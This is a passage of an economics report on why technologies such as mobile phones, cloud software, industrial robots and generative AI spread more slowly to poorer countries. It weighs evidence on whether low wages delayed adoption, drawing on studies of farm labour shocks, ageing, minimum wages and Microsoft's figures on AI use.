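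GSMA estimated that entry-level smartphones would be affordable for almost 1.6 billion people in the usage gap at US$30, and for about 2.2 billion at US$20. Not all of them would buy one, since some cannot read. The median price of an entry-level smartphone in low- and middle-income countries rose from US$50 in 2023 to US$54 in 2024, according to TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People*. In the first quarter of 2026, memory chips cost over twice as much as they had six months earlier, and their price rose by another 80–90% in the next quarter. GSMA attributes the increase to demand from AI data centres. AI investment in rich countries is therefore currently making AI harder to reach for some people in poor countries, since most people without internet access cannot use an online chatbot.

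GSMA's emphasis on cheaper handsets fits its interests, because operators earn money from every new customer. But ITU's figures also support its survey evidence that ownership is the main obstacle. They show that more than two fifths of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries have no mobile phone. GSMA notes that instalment plans could help some of them buy a phone even if prices don't fall.

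### Why cheap labour was little reason to wait

A firm can compare a robot with the workers it would otherwise pay. For most people who buy a phone, the alternative to a call is usually a journey, a wait for news or a landline that the telephone company never installed. Phones did take work from some messengers and switchboard operators, but only a tiny share of buyers were replacing such workers.

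Low wages still make a call less valuable, because the time it saves is worth less. Suppose a farmer without a phone would spend US$1 on bus fares and a day worth US$3 to find out whether a trader is buying. A 10-cent call saves the farmer US$3.90, and would save US$100.90 for somebody whose day is worth US$100. The call is worth making for both, although the richer person gains about 26 times as much. The robot in Lilongwe, by contrast, cost 25 times as much as the worker it would replace.

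The call passes the test partly because it is cheap, since thousands of customers share the cost of a tower and each pays only for the minutes they use. The handset is the only part most users have to buy outright, at a price set largely on world markets. At US$54, it pays for itself after saving the farmer 14 journeys, but after saving the richer person less than one. The handset is also the part of the system where low incomes have most clearly held back use.

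Cheap labour even helped operators in some ways, by lowering the cost of building and guarding towers and by making it possible to sell prepaid credit through many street sellers. In the break-even formula, this would have reduced the deployment wedge for mobile networks.

The wage argument predicts the contrast between phones and robots, but the contrast is weak evidence for the argument because it could also reflect how the two are sold. People can buy phone service one call at a time, while factories cannot buy a robot's work in such small amounts.

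### Leapfrogging

Leapfrogging means skipping an older technology and going straight to a newer one. Mobile telephony is the standard example, because many people in poor countries got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline. WIPO estimated that landlines were used less than cellphones, even though landlines had been available for about a century longer. Mobile also made up 84% of broadband connections in low- and middle-income countries in 2024.

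WIPO calls its figures for 2G, 3G and 4G "compelling evidence of technological leapfrogging", but coverage data cannot support that claim because they show only where operators put up equipment, not whether people used it in place of landlines. In its published report, which draws on the same estimates, WIPO is more careful and acknowledges that the narrowing gap in use may partly reflect features of the newer technologies, such as lower costs and easier scaling.

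Mobile phones were helped by the scarcity of landlines, the lower cost of installing mobile networks, and customers' ability to pay in small amounts. Customers in rich countries had already paid for much of the development, and their demand had brought down the price of handsets. Governments also had to let new operators in, which often meant exposing the state telephone company to competition.

Established interests can block a technology at that last step. In the Center for Global Development's *Robots and Economic Development*, Carl Benedikt Frey cites research by Comin and Hobijn that found resistance is strongest when a new technology has a close predecessor. In nineteenth-century China, boat owners and officials who profited from shipping rice by canal fought the railways. Japan had no comparable lobby, and by 1898 it had more kilometres of railway than China. Landline companies in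 poor countries had few customers, so fewer people had a stake in protecting them. But a state monopoly could still delay competition for years, as Ethiopia's did.

Few other technologies have met all these conditions. Among the 31 technologies in WIPO's data, average use intensity exceeds the advanced level only for 2G and 4G, and both figures measure coverage. The historical record shows no such shortcut for electricity, and the poorest countries have not caught up in using it. Mobile money, which Kenya's largest operator launched in 2007, is probably the best-known second case. It let many people send payments without ever having had a bank account, but it ran on phones that customers already owned and used existing sellers of prepaid credit as its cashiers.

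People who skip fixed lines and have only mobile may also get less than people who have both. Mobile is often the only way to get online in low- and middle-income countries, while many people in high-income countries also have a fixed connection. Yet the average mobile subscription in a high-income country carries about six times as much data as one in a low-income country.

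## Cloud software

Cloud software runs on servers in a data centre, and customers use it over the internet. As with a phone network, customers pay to use equipment that somebody else buys and runs. Unlike phone towers, the servers don't have to be near the people using them. A bookkeeper in Nairobi who opens an accounting program in a web browser may be using a machine in Ireland.

### Renting equipment across a border

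Salesforce, an American firm founded in 1999, was among the first to sell business software by subscription. In 2006 Amazon Web Services began renting out storage and computing power, on which customers could run their own software. Amazon added data centres in Ireland in 2007, Singapore in 2010, São Paulo in 2011 and Sydney in 2012. In 2019 Microsoft opened two sites in South Africa, the first large ones in Africa run by a global cloud provider. Measured by where the equipment was, Africa was therefore 13 years behind the United States. But an African firm with an internet connection and a suitable payment card could rent servers abroad long before that, so the lag in adopting the service was much shorter.

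Renting a server also lets a firm in a poor country benefit from a global provider's cheaper finance instead of borrowing at high interest rates to buy its own. The firm can cancel if the software doesn't suit it, whereas if it had bought a server, it would have to find a buyer for it.

Customs records do not show this kind of capital, because the customer's country imports a service rather than a machine. Economists who measure the spread of technology by equipment imports therefore miss it.

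Subscription prices vary greatly. *Technology Sophistication Across Establishments* (Cirera, Comin and Cruz, 2025) gives typical prices for software that handles accounts and staff records. The most advanced kind, enterprise resource planning (ERP), combines a firm's finance, purchasing, stock and staff records in one system. The table compares the price of a year's subscription for one user with the factory pay figures that ITIF used for robots, US$72,000 in the United States and US$4,200 in the Philippines.

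| Software | Price per user per month | Share of US pay | Share of Philippine pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard office software | US$12–18 | 0.2–0.3% | 3–5% |
| Accounting and staff apps | US$30–200 | 0.5–3% | 9–57% |
| Specialised finance or staff software | US$120–600 | 2–10% | 34–171% |
| ERP | over US$1,700 | over 28% | over 480% |

The ERP price probably overstates the cost of adding one more user, because suppliers often charge a large basic fee. Some suppliers also charge less in poorer countries. Even so, a subscription that is trivial for an American firm can be a serious expense for a Philippine one.

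### Costs that stay local

The customer still needs a computer, electricity and a connection. In the 15 countries that Cirera and colleagues studied, 76% of establishments had all three. WIPO's *Connect, adopt, absorb* calls undersea cables and broadband networks gatekeepers, because other digital technologies have little chance of spreading widely without them. Distance also adds a delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a request to a server 7,000 km away takes at least 70 milliseconds to go there and back. That hardly matters for email, but it can slow software that sends many requests one after another.

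Someone also has to digitise the firm's records. If a shop keeps its stock list in a notebook, staff must type it in before inventory software is useful, and then keep it up to date. This work costs less where wages are low.

Many providers set their prices in dollars, so a fall in the local currency makes the same service more expensive. The Nigerian naira fell from about 460 to the dollar in early 2023 to about 1,500 a year later, which raised the price of a US$15 subscription from about 6,900 naira to about 22,500. A firm that had bought its own server before the fall would have avoided most of that increase.

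### Adoption in Europe

The most consistent figures come from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, which asks firms with at least ten workers whether they pay for cloud services. In 2025, 53% did, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). Only some countries collect figures for smaller firms. Eurostat reports these separately, and DBnomics republishes them in *Cloud computing services by size class of enterprise*. The table also includes national figures from *The use of paid cloud computing services is increasing in Latvian enterprises*, by the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia.

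| Firms | Share paying for cloud services, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Finland | 79% |
| Italy | 76% |
| EU average | 53% |
| Latvia | 44% |
| Bulgaria | about 18% |
| EU, large firms | 85% |
| EU, small and medium-sized firms | 52% |
| Sweden, fewer than 10 workers | 32% |
| Spain, fewer than 10 workers | 12% |

Bulgaria had the EU's lowest share of enterprises using paid cloud computing. The EU average was 17.8% in 2014, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Records Lowest Share of Enterprises Using Paid Cloud Computing Services* (2026), so Bulgaria was about 11 years behind it. Bulgaria was further behind Finland, which had already passed that level by 2014. Latvia was just over two years behind the EU average, which was 45.3% in 2023. Bulgaria and Latvia are both high-income countries, so a country can lag far behind in cloud use without having a low national income.

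Firms with fewer than ten workers use paid cloud services much less than larger firms do, even in countries where the services are easy to get. In Sweden, 28% of these very small firms used them in 2017 and only 32% did in 2025, after a peak of 34%. Adoption among such firms may therefore level off far below 100%. In Germany, by contrast, the share rose from 18% in 2018 to 31% in 2023.

These figures leave out firms that use only free services. In Latvia, 51.9% of firms used a cloud service in 2025, but only 44.1% paid for one. The difference may be larger in poorer countries, where a free email account or messaging app saves a larger share of a firm's income.

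Most customers rent fairly simple tools. Among EU firms that pay for cloud services, 85.2% use them for email, 58.2% for finance or accounting software and 30.1% for ERP, according to EUbusiness' *53% of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025*. That is about 45% of all firms for email, 31% for finance or accounting and 16% for ERP.

Subscriptions let firms start without buying a server, but most firms that use ERP, which is more complex software, still run it in other ways. The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind* reports that 41% of small firms and 89% of large ones used ERP of any kind in 2025. Since at least 41% of all firms had it and only about 16% rented it, at most two fifths of ERP users were renting.

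### Lags in poorer countries

Figures that use the same definition are scarce outside Europe. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) includes a new survey of formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. The report gives no cloud adoption rate, but it combines the shares of firms that have a website, use messaging apps and use standard software such as spreadsheets into one measure. On this measure, small firms in the six developing countries were only 3 percentage points behind small American firms. For firms with 20 or more workers, the gap was 6 points.

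None of the six is a low-income country, and the survey leaves out most workplaces. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in firms with fewer than ten people, and more than half of all workers are self-employed. Having the software is also a poor measure of how much people use it. More than 70% of the small firms surveyed in the developing countries had standard software, but only about 30% of workers used a computer every day.

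Websites, which usually run on rented servers, allow a rough estimate of the lag for a wider group of countries. In 2024 research cited by the World Bank, fewer than 50% of firms in developing economies had a website, compared with more than 82% in advanced economies. In the late 2000s the shares were 26% and 55%, so developing economies lagged by more than about 15 years. Their share rose from 47% of the advanced-economy share to at most about 60% over that period. Some firms may have skipped a website because a free social media page was enough.

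### Tools that firms have but use little

In the World Bank's Firm Adoption of Technology survey, firms report which technologies they use and which they use most. Cirera and colleagues analysed answers collected between 2019 and 2023 from 21,055 establishments in 15 countries, ranging from Burkina Faso to South Korea. The survey covers 63 business functions, such as marketing, payments and harvesting, and 305 technologies. Experts ranked the technologies for each function from simplest to most sophisticated. For business administration, the ranking runs from handwritten records through standard software, mobile apps and specialised software to enterprise resource planning (ERP).

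For each function, the economists compared the most sophisticated technology an establishment had (MAX) with the one it used most widely (MOST). Suppose a wholesaler has ERP but keeps most of its accounts in spreadsheets. On a scale from 1 for handwriting to 5 for ERP, its MAX is 5 and its MOST is 2. The wholesaler would appear fully up to date in a survey that recorded only whether firms had ERP.

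When establishments used several technologies for a function, the one they used most was simpler than their most advanced one in 63% of cases. This gap was just as common in older establishments and where the advanced technology had been in place for longer, so it does not seem to disappear as staff learn. Each additional technology raised the sophistication of the most advanced one (MAX) by about one level, but that of the most used one (MOST) by only a quarter of a level. In low-income countries, MOST stopped rising once establishments were about ten years old, while MAX kept rising. Productivity was more closely related to MOST than to MAX, although this does not prove that using better tools more widely would raise productivity.

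The 63% covers everything from hoes to software and includes high-income countries, so it is not an estimate for cloud software or for poor countries alone. It may also be too high because of errors in the answers. If a manager wrongly reports having an advanced tool, the survey will record a gap that does not exist. When interviewers surveyed about 100 Kenyan establishments a second time, many answers about particular technologies changed.

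Still, the result suggests that the historical pattern of quick arrival but limited use also occurs inside firms. The World Bank lists a background paper for the 2026 report, by Cirera, Comin, Cruz and Kyungmin Lee, on lessons for AI from earlier digital technologies. The report cites evidence that firms that used more advanced technology before the AI boom, including cloud computing, have adopted generative AI at much higher rates. Cloud software may have prepared these firms for AI, or well-run firms may simply adopt both.

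### What holds firms back

Low clerical wages could discourage firms from adopting expensive software, but they matter little when software is cheap. At 2,000 working hours a year, the factory pay used above comes to US$36 an hour in the United States and US$2.10 in the Philippines. If clerks earn the same, a US$15 monthly subscription pays for itself by saving 25 minutes of work a month in the United States and about seven hours in the Philippines. A US$300 monthly subscription has to save about eight hours in the United States and 143 in the Philippines, which is most of a full-time worker's month. Clerks may earn more than factory workers, in which case the software would not have to save as much time.

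Low wages could also help explain shallow use, because suppliers often charge per user. A firm might buy one licence for its accountant and keep everyone else on spreadsheets. But wages do not explain why, in the same countries, large firms are more than twice as likely as small ones to have ERP. A large firm can spread the cost of setup and training over more transactions, and it has more departments to coordinate.

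Management and skills probably matter too. Cirera and colleagues found that establishments more often underused their best technology where there were signs of management mistakes or shortages of skills and physical capital. The World Bank (2022) also concluded from the same survey programme that most firms in developing countries are far from the technological frontier and may not realise how far.

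Informal firms have fewer reasons to use business software, because many do not have to file accounts or send formal invoices. *Exploring the Drivers and Performance Impacts of Advanced Digital Technologies*, a study of firms in Chile, Colombia and Ecuador, lists widespread informal work among Latin America's obstacles, along with low spending on research and a lack of quality certification. Rules on paperwork can give firms more reason to use software. Since 2019 Italian law has required most firms to invoice one another electronically, which may be one reason Italy ranks second in the EU for cloud use.

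Firms need an internet connection to use cloud software, but having one does not guarantee use. In the EU, 95% of firms have broadband, while only 53% pay for cloud services. Where service is poor, reliability can make a large difference. In Mali, improving the reliability of a mobile app for community health workers more than doubled their chances of completing the minimum number of home visits.

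Some data laws prevent firms from renting servers abroad. Since 2018, for example, India's central bank has required payment companies to store payment data only in India. A large market can attract providers that build data centres locally, but a small one may not. In a 2025 report, the World Bank advised the countries least ready for AI to rely mainly on cloud computing and foreign data centres, and to invest in electricity and broadband at home. A law that keeps data inside the country would make that advice harder to follow.

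Data laws and internet connections explain little of the difference between Bulgaria and Finland, since both countries apply the same EU data protection law and most firms in the EU have broadband. Bulgarian firms are behind in digital technology more generally. Only 38% of small and medium-sized firms in Bulgaria, compared with 94% in Finland, have what Eurostat calls basic digital intensity, which means using at least four of 12 digital technologies. Lower wages may contribute to this, as may differences in skills, management and industry.

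## Did low wages delay adoption?

The table compares the four technologies. Only phones have recent figures for the World Bank's income groups, so the other rows use individual countries or broader groups.

| Technology | Adoption lag | Usage lag | Gap in use | Replaces labour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerically controlled machine tools | 3 to 11 years in six European countries; no dates for poorer ones | At least 16 years for India and Brazil (1983–85) | India had 7% as many per engineering worker as the United States, Brazil 9% (1983–85) | Yes, mainly machinists |
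| Industrial robots | At most 42 years in India, Indonesia and the Philippines | About 22 years for Mexico, 9 for China (2025) | Mexico has 20% as many per factory worker as the United States, China 60% (2025); India had 1.5% (2017) | Yes, mainly manual workers |
| Mobile phones | About 8 years on average after the first commercial network | 8 years for developing countries (2013) | Ownership in low-income countries is at most 60% of the high-income level (2026) | Hardly |
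| Cloud software | No estimate | Over about 15 years for company websites, a rough proxy (2024) | Under 50% of firms in developing economies have a website, against over 82% in advanced ones | Partly, clerical workers |

The evidence partly fits the argument that low wages delay adoption. Mobile phones are common even in low-income countries, while robots hardly appear there. India was also further behind the United States in robots in 2017 than it had been in machine tools in the 1980s, as one would expect if precision gives firms a reason to buy machine tools even where wages are low. The argument fits cloud software less well. A website costs little and replaces almost no workers, yet developing economies trail by about as many years in websites as India did in machine tools.

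Four cases cannot settle the question, because countries with low wages also tend to have a shortage of technicians, expensive loans, unreliable power and few factories of the kind that use many robots. *Aging Economies and AI Adoption* (Nguyen, 2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), illustrates how closely such conditions are linked. Across about 140 countries, the correlation between the logarithm of income per person and the share of people online is 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The technologies also differ in other ways, such as how much a user has to buy at once.

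Better evidence comes from cases in which labour became scarcer or more expensive for reasons unrelated to machines. Economists have used such cases to test three claims:

- Labour costs affect when a firm buys a machine.
- Wages explain most of the gap in use between rich and poor countries.
- A government can speed up adoption by raising wages.

Even if labour costs affect when firms buy machines, they may not explain most of the gap between countries, because finance or skills could matter more. A wage rise might also have little effect on adoption in a country where machines cost far more than they save.

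### Farms that lost their workers

Between 1942 and 1964, agreements with Mexico allowed American farmers to hire Mexican labourers, known as braceros, for a few weeks or months at a time. At its height the programme brought in almost half a million workers a year. The US government ended it on 31 December 1964, hoping to improve pay and employment for American farm workers.

*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compares states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had not. Farm wages rose no faster in the states that had relied heavily on them. In the paper's model, if farmers had kept the same equipment and crops, wages would have risen by about 12% in a state where braceros made up 30% of seasonal farm labour. The wage data rule out an effect that large.

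Farmers seem to have replaced the missing workers with machines where they could. Tomato harvesters, which roughly doubled the amount one worker could harvest, had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought them. As soon as the programme ended, many growers in California switched to harvesters, while there was no similar switch in Ohio, which the change did not affect. No comparable machine existed for crops such as asparagus, strawberries and lettuce. Clemens and colleagues followed six crops that farmers could not readily mechanise, and production of five of them fell substantially in the affected states and stayed lower.

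Mechanisation could instead have helped end the bracero programme, if growers stopped defending it because they already had machines to replace the workers. Votes in Congress suggest otherwise, since support fell only among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros. Clemens and colleagues also found little sign that unauthorised workers replaced the braceros in the short term. Their clearest evidence on machines is still limited, because it compares one crop in two states.

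When labour became scarce, growers bought machines, which relieved the shortage before pay could rise much. The flat wages therefore do not count against the wage argument. A study that looked for mechanisation only where wages had risen would have missed this case.

The Mississippi flood of 1927 had a similar but slower effect. White landowners there depended on low-paid Black labourers and sharecroppers, and used laws and violence to keep them. When the river broke through its levees in 145 places, many Black families ended up in relief camps, where landowners often forced them to work. Large numbers then left for good.

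*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compared flooded counties with similar unflooded ones in the same state. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14% in flooded counties relative to the others. By 1940 flooded counties had farm machinery worth substantially more, and the gap kept growing until 1970. Few farms in the region had tractors in the 1930s, and mechanical cotton pickers spread mainly in the 1950s and 1960s. California's tomato growers, by contrast, could buy a suitable machine straight away.

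The flood also destroyed equipment, so farmers may have just replaced old machines with modern ones. Hornbeck and Naidu consider this unlikely, because farmers at first also rebuilt their stocks of mules and horses. They also checked counties near other southern rivers that had not flooded, and found no similar mechanisation. The lack of wage figures for individual counties is a harder problem. The total population hardly changed, because White people moved in as Black people left, so it is unclear how much labour costs rose.

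The landowners tried hard to stop their workers from leaving, and the value of their farmland did not jump when they began to mechanise. So they had probably not been overlooking a profitable machine. The old methods suited them as long as labour was that cheap.

Wages may also help explain why American farms used horses and tractors side by side for about half a century. In 2014 the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri modelled farmers who face no obstacles and choose the cheaper method. The model reproduces the slow spread of tractors once it includes how wages actually changed and how the machines gradually improved. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) summarises the finding by saying that stagnant wages slowed adoption before 1940.

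A model that leaves out obstacles to adoption can fit the record even if obstacles existed. Small farms and a shortage of credit could have produced a similar curve. Tractors also reduced demand for farm workers, which may have helped keep wages low.

Factories seem to respond as farms do. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite research by Ethan Lewis on American cities in the 1980s. Where fewer low-skilled immigrants arrived, plants making equipment and metal products adopted more automation.

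Together, these cases are good evidence that labour costs affect when firms buy machines. But the machines were already on the market, and American buyers could usually find dealers and mechanics. Labour costs may matter less where nobody sells or repairs the machines.

### Cotton spinning in rich and poor countries

The best-known historical argument about wages and machines in different countries concerns the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine from the 1760s that let one person spin many threads at once. Britain had about 20,000 jennies by the late 1780s, France about 900 and India none. The economic historian Robert Allen argued in 2009 that wages explained the difference. He calculated that a jenny cost as much as an English spinner earned in 134 days or a French spinner earned in 311. He estimated the yearly return on buying one at 38% in England and 2.5% in France, and found that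 a buyer in India would have lost money.

Ugo Gragnolati and two colleagues reworked Allen's figures in 2011 and argued that the jenny would have been profitable in France too, if spinners had used it to make more yarn instead of working fewer hours. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected records of British hand spinners' earnings and reported in 2019 that spinning was badly paid and that wages had not risen much before the jenny appeared. This second objection is more damaging because Allen's argument depends on spinners' labour being expensive in Britain. The jenny is therefore weak evidence that low wages delayed the adoption of machines elsewhere.

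In Gregory Clark's comparison of cotton mills in 1910, Indian mills paid less than a tenth of the New England wage but still ran power-driven spindles and looms. They needed nearly six times as many workers for the same output, so their labour cost per yard of cloth was roughly half that of New England mills. If low wages delay adoption, we would therefore expect some delay in India, but a much shorter one than the wage gap alone suggests.

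Clark considered and rejected the explanation that mill owners chose to put more people on each machine because labour was cheap. His evidence comes from countries that already had mills, so it cannot show whether low wages delayed the first mills.

### How much of the gap wages explain

Economists have data on modern factories in many countries, but it is hard to find something that changes the cost of labour and has no other connection with machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo used ageing. Factory work that needs strength and dexterity falls mainly to people under 56, so employers in an ageing country run short of workers for it. The size of each age group depends largely on births decades earlier, when nobody could have been planning for robots.

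"Demographics and Automation", by Acemoglu and Restrepo, compares ageing with robot adoption in 60 countries. It measures ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the number of people aged 56 and over for each person aged 21 to 55, and adoption as the growth in robots per thousand industrial workers between 1993 and 2014. A country whose ratio of older to younger people rose by 0.2 more than another's added about three more robots per thousand workers over the period. The difference in ageing between Germany and the United States is roughly 0.2, which accounts for about half of the difference in how many robots the two countries added.

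Two checks make it less likely that something other than ageing explains the result. When the economists predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, the estimated effect was slightly larger. In the second check, countries that aged faster imported more numerically controlled machines and automatic welding machines, but not more computers or manual machine tools. If they were simply more modern or better at investing, they should have imported more of all four.

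Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between the 60 countries. The article's introduction also gives a figure of "close to a half", which seems to come from a regression that includes differences between world regions and accounts for 48%. According to MIT News, the share is 20% for robot imports, for which the data cover more countries.

These percentages describe differences among countries with robot statistics, just over half of which belong to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They don't measure how much of the gap between rich and poor countries wages explain. Adding controls for schooling, women's employment and the initial number of robots reduces the estimated effect of ageing by about a third. Acemoglu and Restrepo doubt that all these controls belong in the comparison, because ageing itself affects some of them. Ageing may also affect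 robot adoption through finance. Nguyen points out that people tend to save more as they get older, so an ageing country may have cheaper capital as well as scarcer labour.

Presidente (2020), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, looked instead at laws and unions that strengthen workers' bargaining position, using data on 53 countries from 1995 to 2013. Countries whose constitutions protected labour rights most strongly added about 0.5 more robots per thousand workers over the period than those with the weakest protection, a large difference given that the average country had only 0.45 in 2013. The effect of union membership was clear only among OECD countries.

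Presidente's results imply that labour institutions explain roughly 4% to 20% of the variation between countries. Presidente reports 10% to 34%, but those figures are shares of the variation that the whole model explains, which is only 35% to 59% of the total.

Countries with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so Presidente also compared industries. Robots became more attractive as computer chips got cheaper. When chip prices fell by 10%, an industry with unusually many workers on strike before 1995 bought about 23 more robots a year than an average one. This comparison removes many differences between countries, but it suggests that firms may buy robots to avoid strikes rather than high wages.

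The IMF paper has the widest coverage of poor countries. Nguyen used World Bank surveys of 89,380 firms in 144 countries between 2022 and 2025. The firms described recent improvements to their production in their own words. A language model classified the answers and identified 1,656 firms, or 1.9%, that had adopted AI, robots or other automation. Only 221 of them mentioned AI, so the results are mainly about automation in general.

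After controlling for income, internet use, firm size, industry and region, firms were about 0.6 percentage points more likely to have adopted automation for every ten more people aged 65 or over per 100 people of working age in their country. The effect was also present among firms in low- and middle-income countries, though large firms accounted for most of it. It was stronger where wages made up more of a firm's costs, which fits with firms responding to the price of labour.

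The table applies Nguyen's estimate to the differences in automation between Europe and Central Asia and two poorer regions.

| Region | People aged 65+ per 100 of working age | Firms adopting automation | Gap with Europe and Central Asia | Part of the gap that ageing would explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | 28.3 | 3.29% | – | – |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 5.9 | 0.92% | 2.4 points | 1.3 points |
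| South Asia | 10.2 | 0.16% | 3.1 points | 1.1 points |

By this rough calculation, ageing would explain just over half of the gap for Sub-Saharan Africa and about a third for South Asia. But South Asia has an older population than Sub-Saharan Africa and a far lower adoption rate, so something else must matter a great deal. The survey answers are also an imperfect measure, because a firm that automated years ago or did not describe its new machine counts as a non-adopter.

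The claim that wages explain most of the adoption gap between rich and poor countries is unproven. The studies of ageing and labour law measure conditions that make labour scarce or expensive, not wages themselves. Those conditions overlap, so the shares they explain cannot be added together. Even among countries with good data, much of the variation remains unexplained. For example, South Korea leads the United States in robot adoption despite lower pay.

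### Raising the minimum wage

Minimum wages allow a more direct test because governments set them and can change them quickly. The table summarises three studies of factory robots.

| Country and period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2004–07 | Neighbouring cities on either side of a provincial border | Negligible effect |
| China, 2008–12 | The same | A 10% higher minimum wage raised the share of firms adopting robots by 0.11 percentage points |
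| United States, 1992–2021 | Firms on either side of a state border | A 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% |
| Turkey, 2016 | Firms with more and fewer minimum-wage workers | No significant effect overall, but an increase among medium-sized and large firms |

The Chinese results come from Fan, Hu and Tang, in *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*. On average only 0.19% of firms adopted robots between 2008 and 2012, so an extra 0.11 percentage points is an increase of more than half, but only about one additional firm in 900. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, found a much smaller relative effect in the United States.

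Comparing places on either side of a border is useful because they probably have similar suppliers and customers, but firms may have moved across the border when the minimum wage changed. Both studies also rely heavily on import records, which miss robots bought from a domestic maker or through a dealer. This was a smaller problem for China, which still imported most of its robots at the time, according to Freeman, Liu and colleagues in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*. They also found that minimum wages increased robot adoption, particularly among large firms and in industries with a lot of routine work.

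The change in China between the two periods may matter as much as the size of the effect. Robots were getting better and Chinese wages were rising, so more firms were probably close to the break-even point after 2008. A small rise in labour costs can persuade such firms to buy robots, but it has no effect yet where robots are far too expensive. In the earlier Philippine example, a robot system took 30 years to pay for itself, and it would still take more than 22 if wages there rose by a third.

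Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016, and Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun (2024), in *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey*, examined which manufacturers then imported robots. Only 716 of the country's 465,587 manufacturing firms imported any during the study period, including 258 of the 2,006 firms with at least 250 workers. More than 40% of all workers earned the minimum wage, but only 4.8% of those in robot-importing firms did. The increase therefore fell mostly on firms that were unlikely to buy a robot at any realistic wage.

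Medium-sized and large firms with more minimum-wage workers became more likely to import robots, especially if they employed many people in routine jobs. The size of this effect is uncertain. For large firms, Akgunduz and colleagues report 2.7% in the abstract but 2% in the results. They also don't make clear how large a difference in the share of minimum-wage workers the figure refers to.

There is reasonable evidence that higher minimum wages lead some larger factories in middle- and high-income countries to buy robots sooner. None of these studies covers a low-income country, where most people work for themselves or in tiny firms that a minimum wage may not reach. The effect on timing could also be small. In the lag formula, a 10% rise in unit labour cost brings break-even forward by less than two years if machine costs fall 5% a year, and by about five months if they fall 20% a year.

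Forcing wages up can also lead producers to cut output instead of adopting machines, as happened with asparagus and strawberries after the bracero programme ended. And firms have no new reason to automate if wages rise only as fast as output per worker.

### Machines designed for expensive labour

Wages may also influence which machines are invented. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, studied patents by 3,236 firms that invent machinery. These firms sell to customers in many countries, so their inventions should depend on what those customers pay their workers. The economists estimated the wages paid by each firm's customers from wages in 41 countries, giving more weight to countries where the firm had previously sought more patents.

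When low-skilled wages in a firm's markets rose by 1%, the firm later filed 2% to 5% more automation patents. Its other machinery patents did not increase, so a general boom in those markets is an unlikely explanation. Higher pay for skilled workers had the opposite effect, perhaps because automated machines need skilled people to run them.

Germany's Hartz reforms allow a test in the other direction. Between 2003 and 2005 they changed benefits and employment rules, which brought more people into low-paid work and lowered labour costs. Foreign machine makers that depended more on the German market then produced fewer automation patents than those that depended on it less. Their automation patents also fell relative to their other machinery patents, so a general decline in German demand for machinery would not easily explain the result. Demand for automated machines in particular could still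 have changed for some other reason.

Hémous and colleagues stress that inventing a machine is different from adopting one, and their results do not show how quickly any country bought the machines. But the results suggest another way cheap labour could leave a country behind. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries with rapidly ageing populations both use and export more automation equipment. Poor countries therefore import many of their machines from places where workers are scarce. In *Automation and Appropriate Technology*, de Souza and Rodrigo (2026) describe the resulting mismatch: robots require capital, which developing countries lack, and replace labour, which is abundant there. A simpler machine that needed less capital might break even sooner in those countries, but manufacturers have little reason to design one for customers with cheap labour.

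## Generative AI across countries since 2022

Generative AI has almost no adoption lag when measured by first use in each country, since ChatGPT reached virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. Regular use followed soon after. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) studied people who had at least five conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot between April and September 2024, taking up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories. The sample contained 54,841 people, or about 242 per country or territory, so almost everywhere had a couple of hundred repeat users within two years of the release.

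A few hundred users are enough for a technology to count as having arrived in a country, as with India's 250 robots in 2003, but that number is little guide to how much the country uses it. Low-income countries have about 9% of the world's people but accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024, according to research that Daepp and Slaughter cite.

### Microsoft's count of users

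Microsoft, which sells AI services, produces the broadest regular estimates of generative AI use. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts with anonymised usage records from its platforms, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems.

The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and from IT之家's Chinese news report on the September 2026 edition, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

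| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The world averages imply that only about a fifth of the world's working-age people live in what Microsoft calls the Global North, so its Global South must include both China and India. They also imply that about two thirds of AI users live in the Global South, even though a smaller share of people there use AI.

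Microsoft describes the divide as widening, and it is in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups has hardly changed. Equal percentage growth adds more points to the larger share. For example, if use doubles from 20% to 40% in one country and from 10% to 20% in another, the gap grows from 10 points to 20, but the first country still has twice the share of users.

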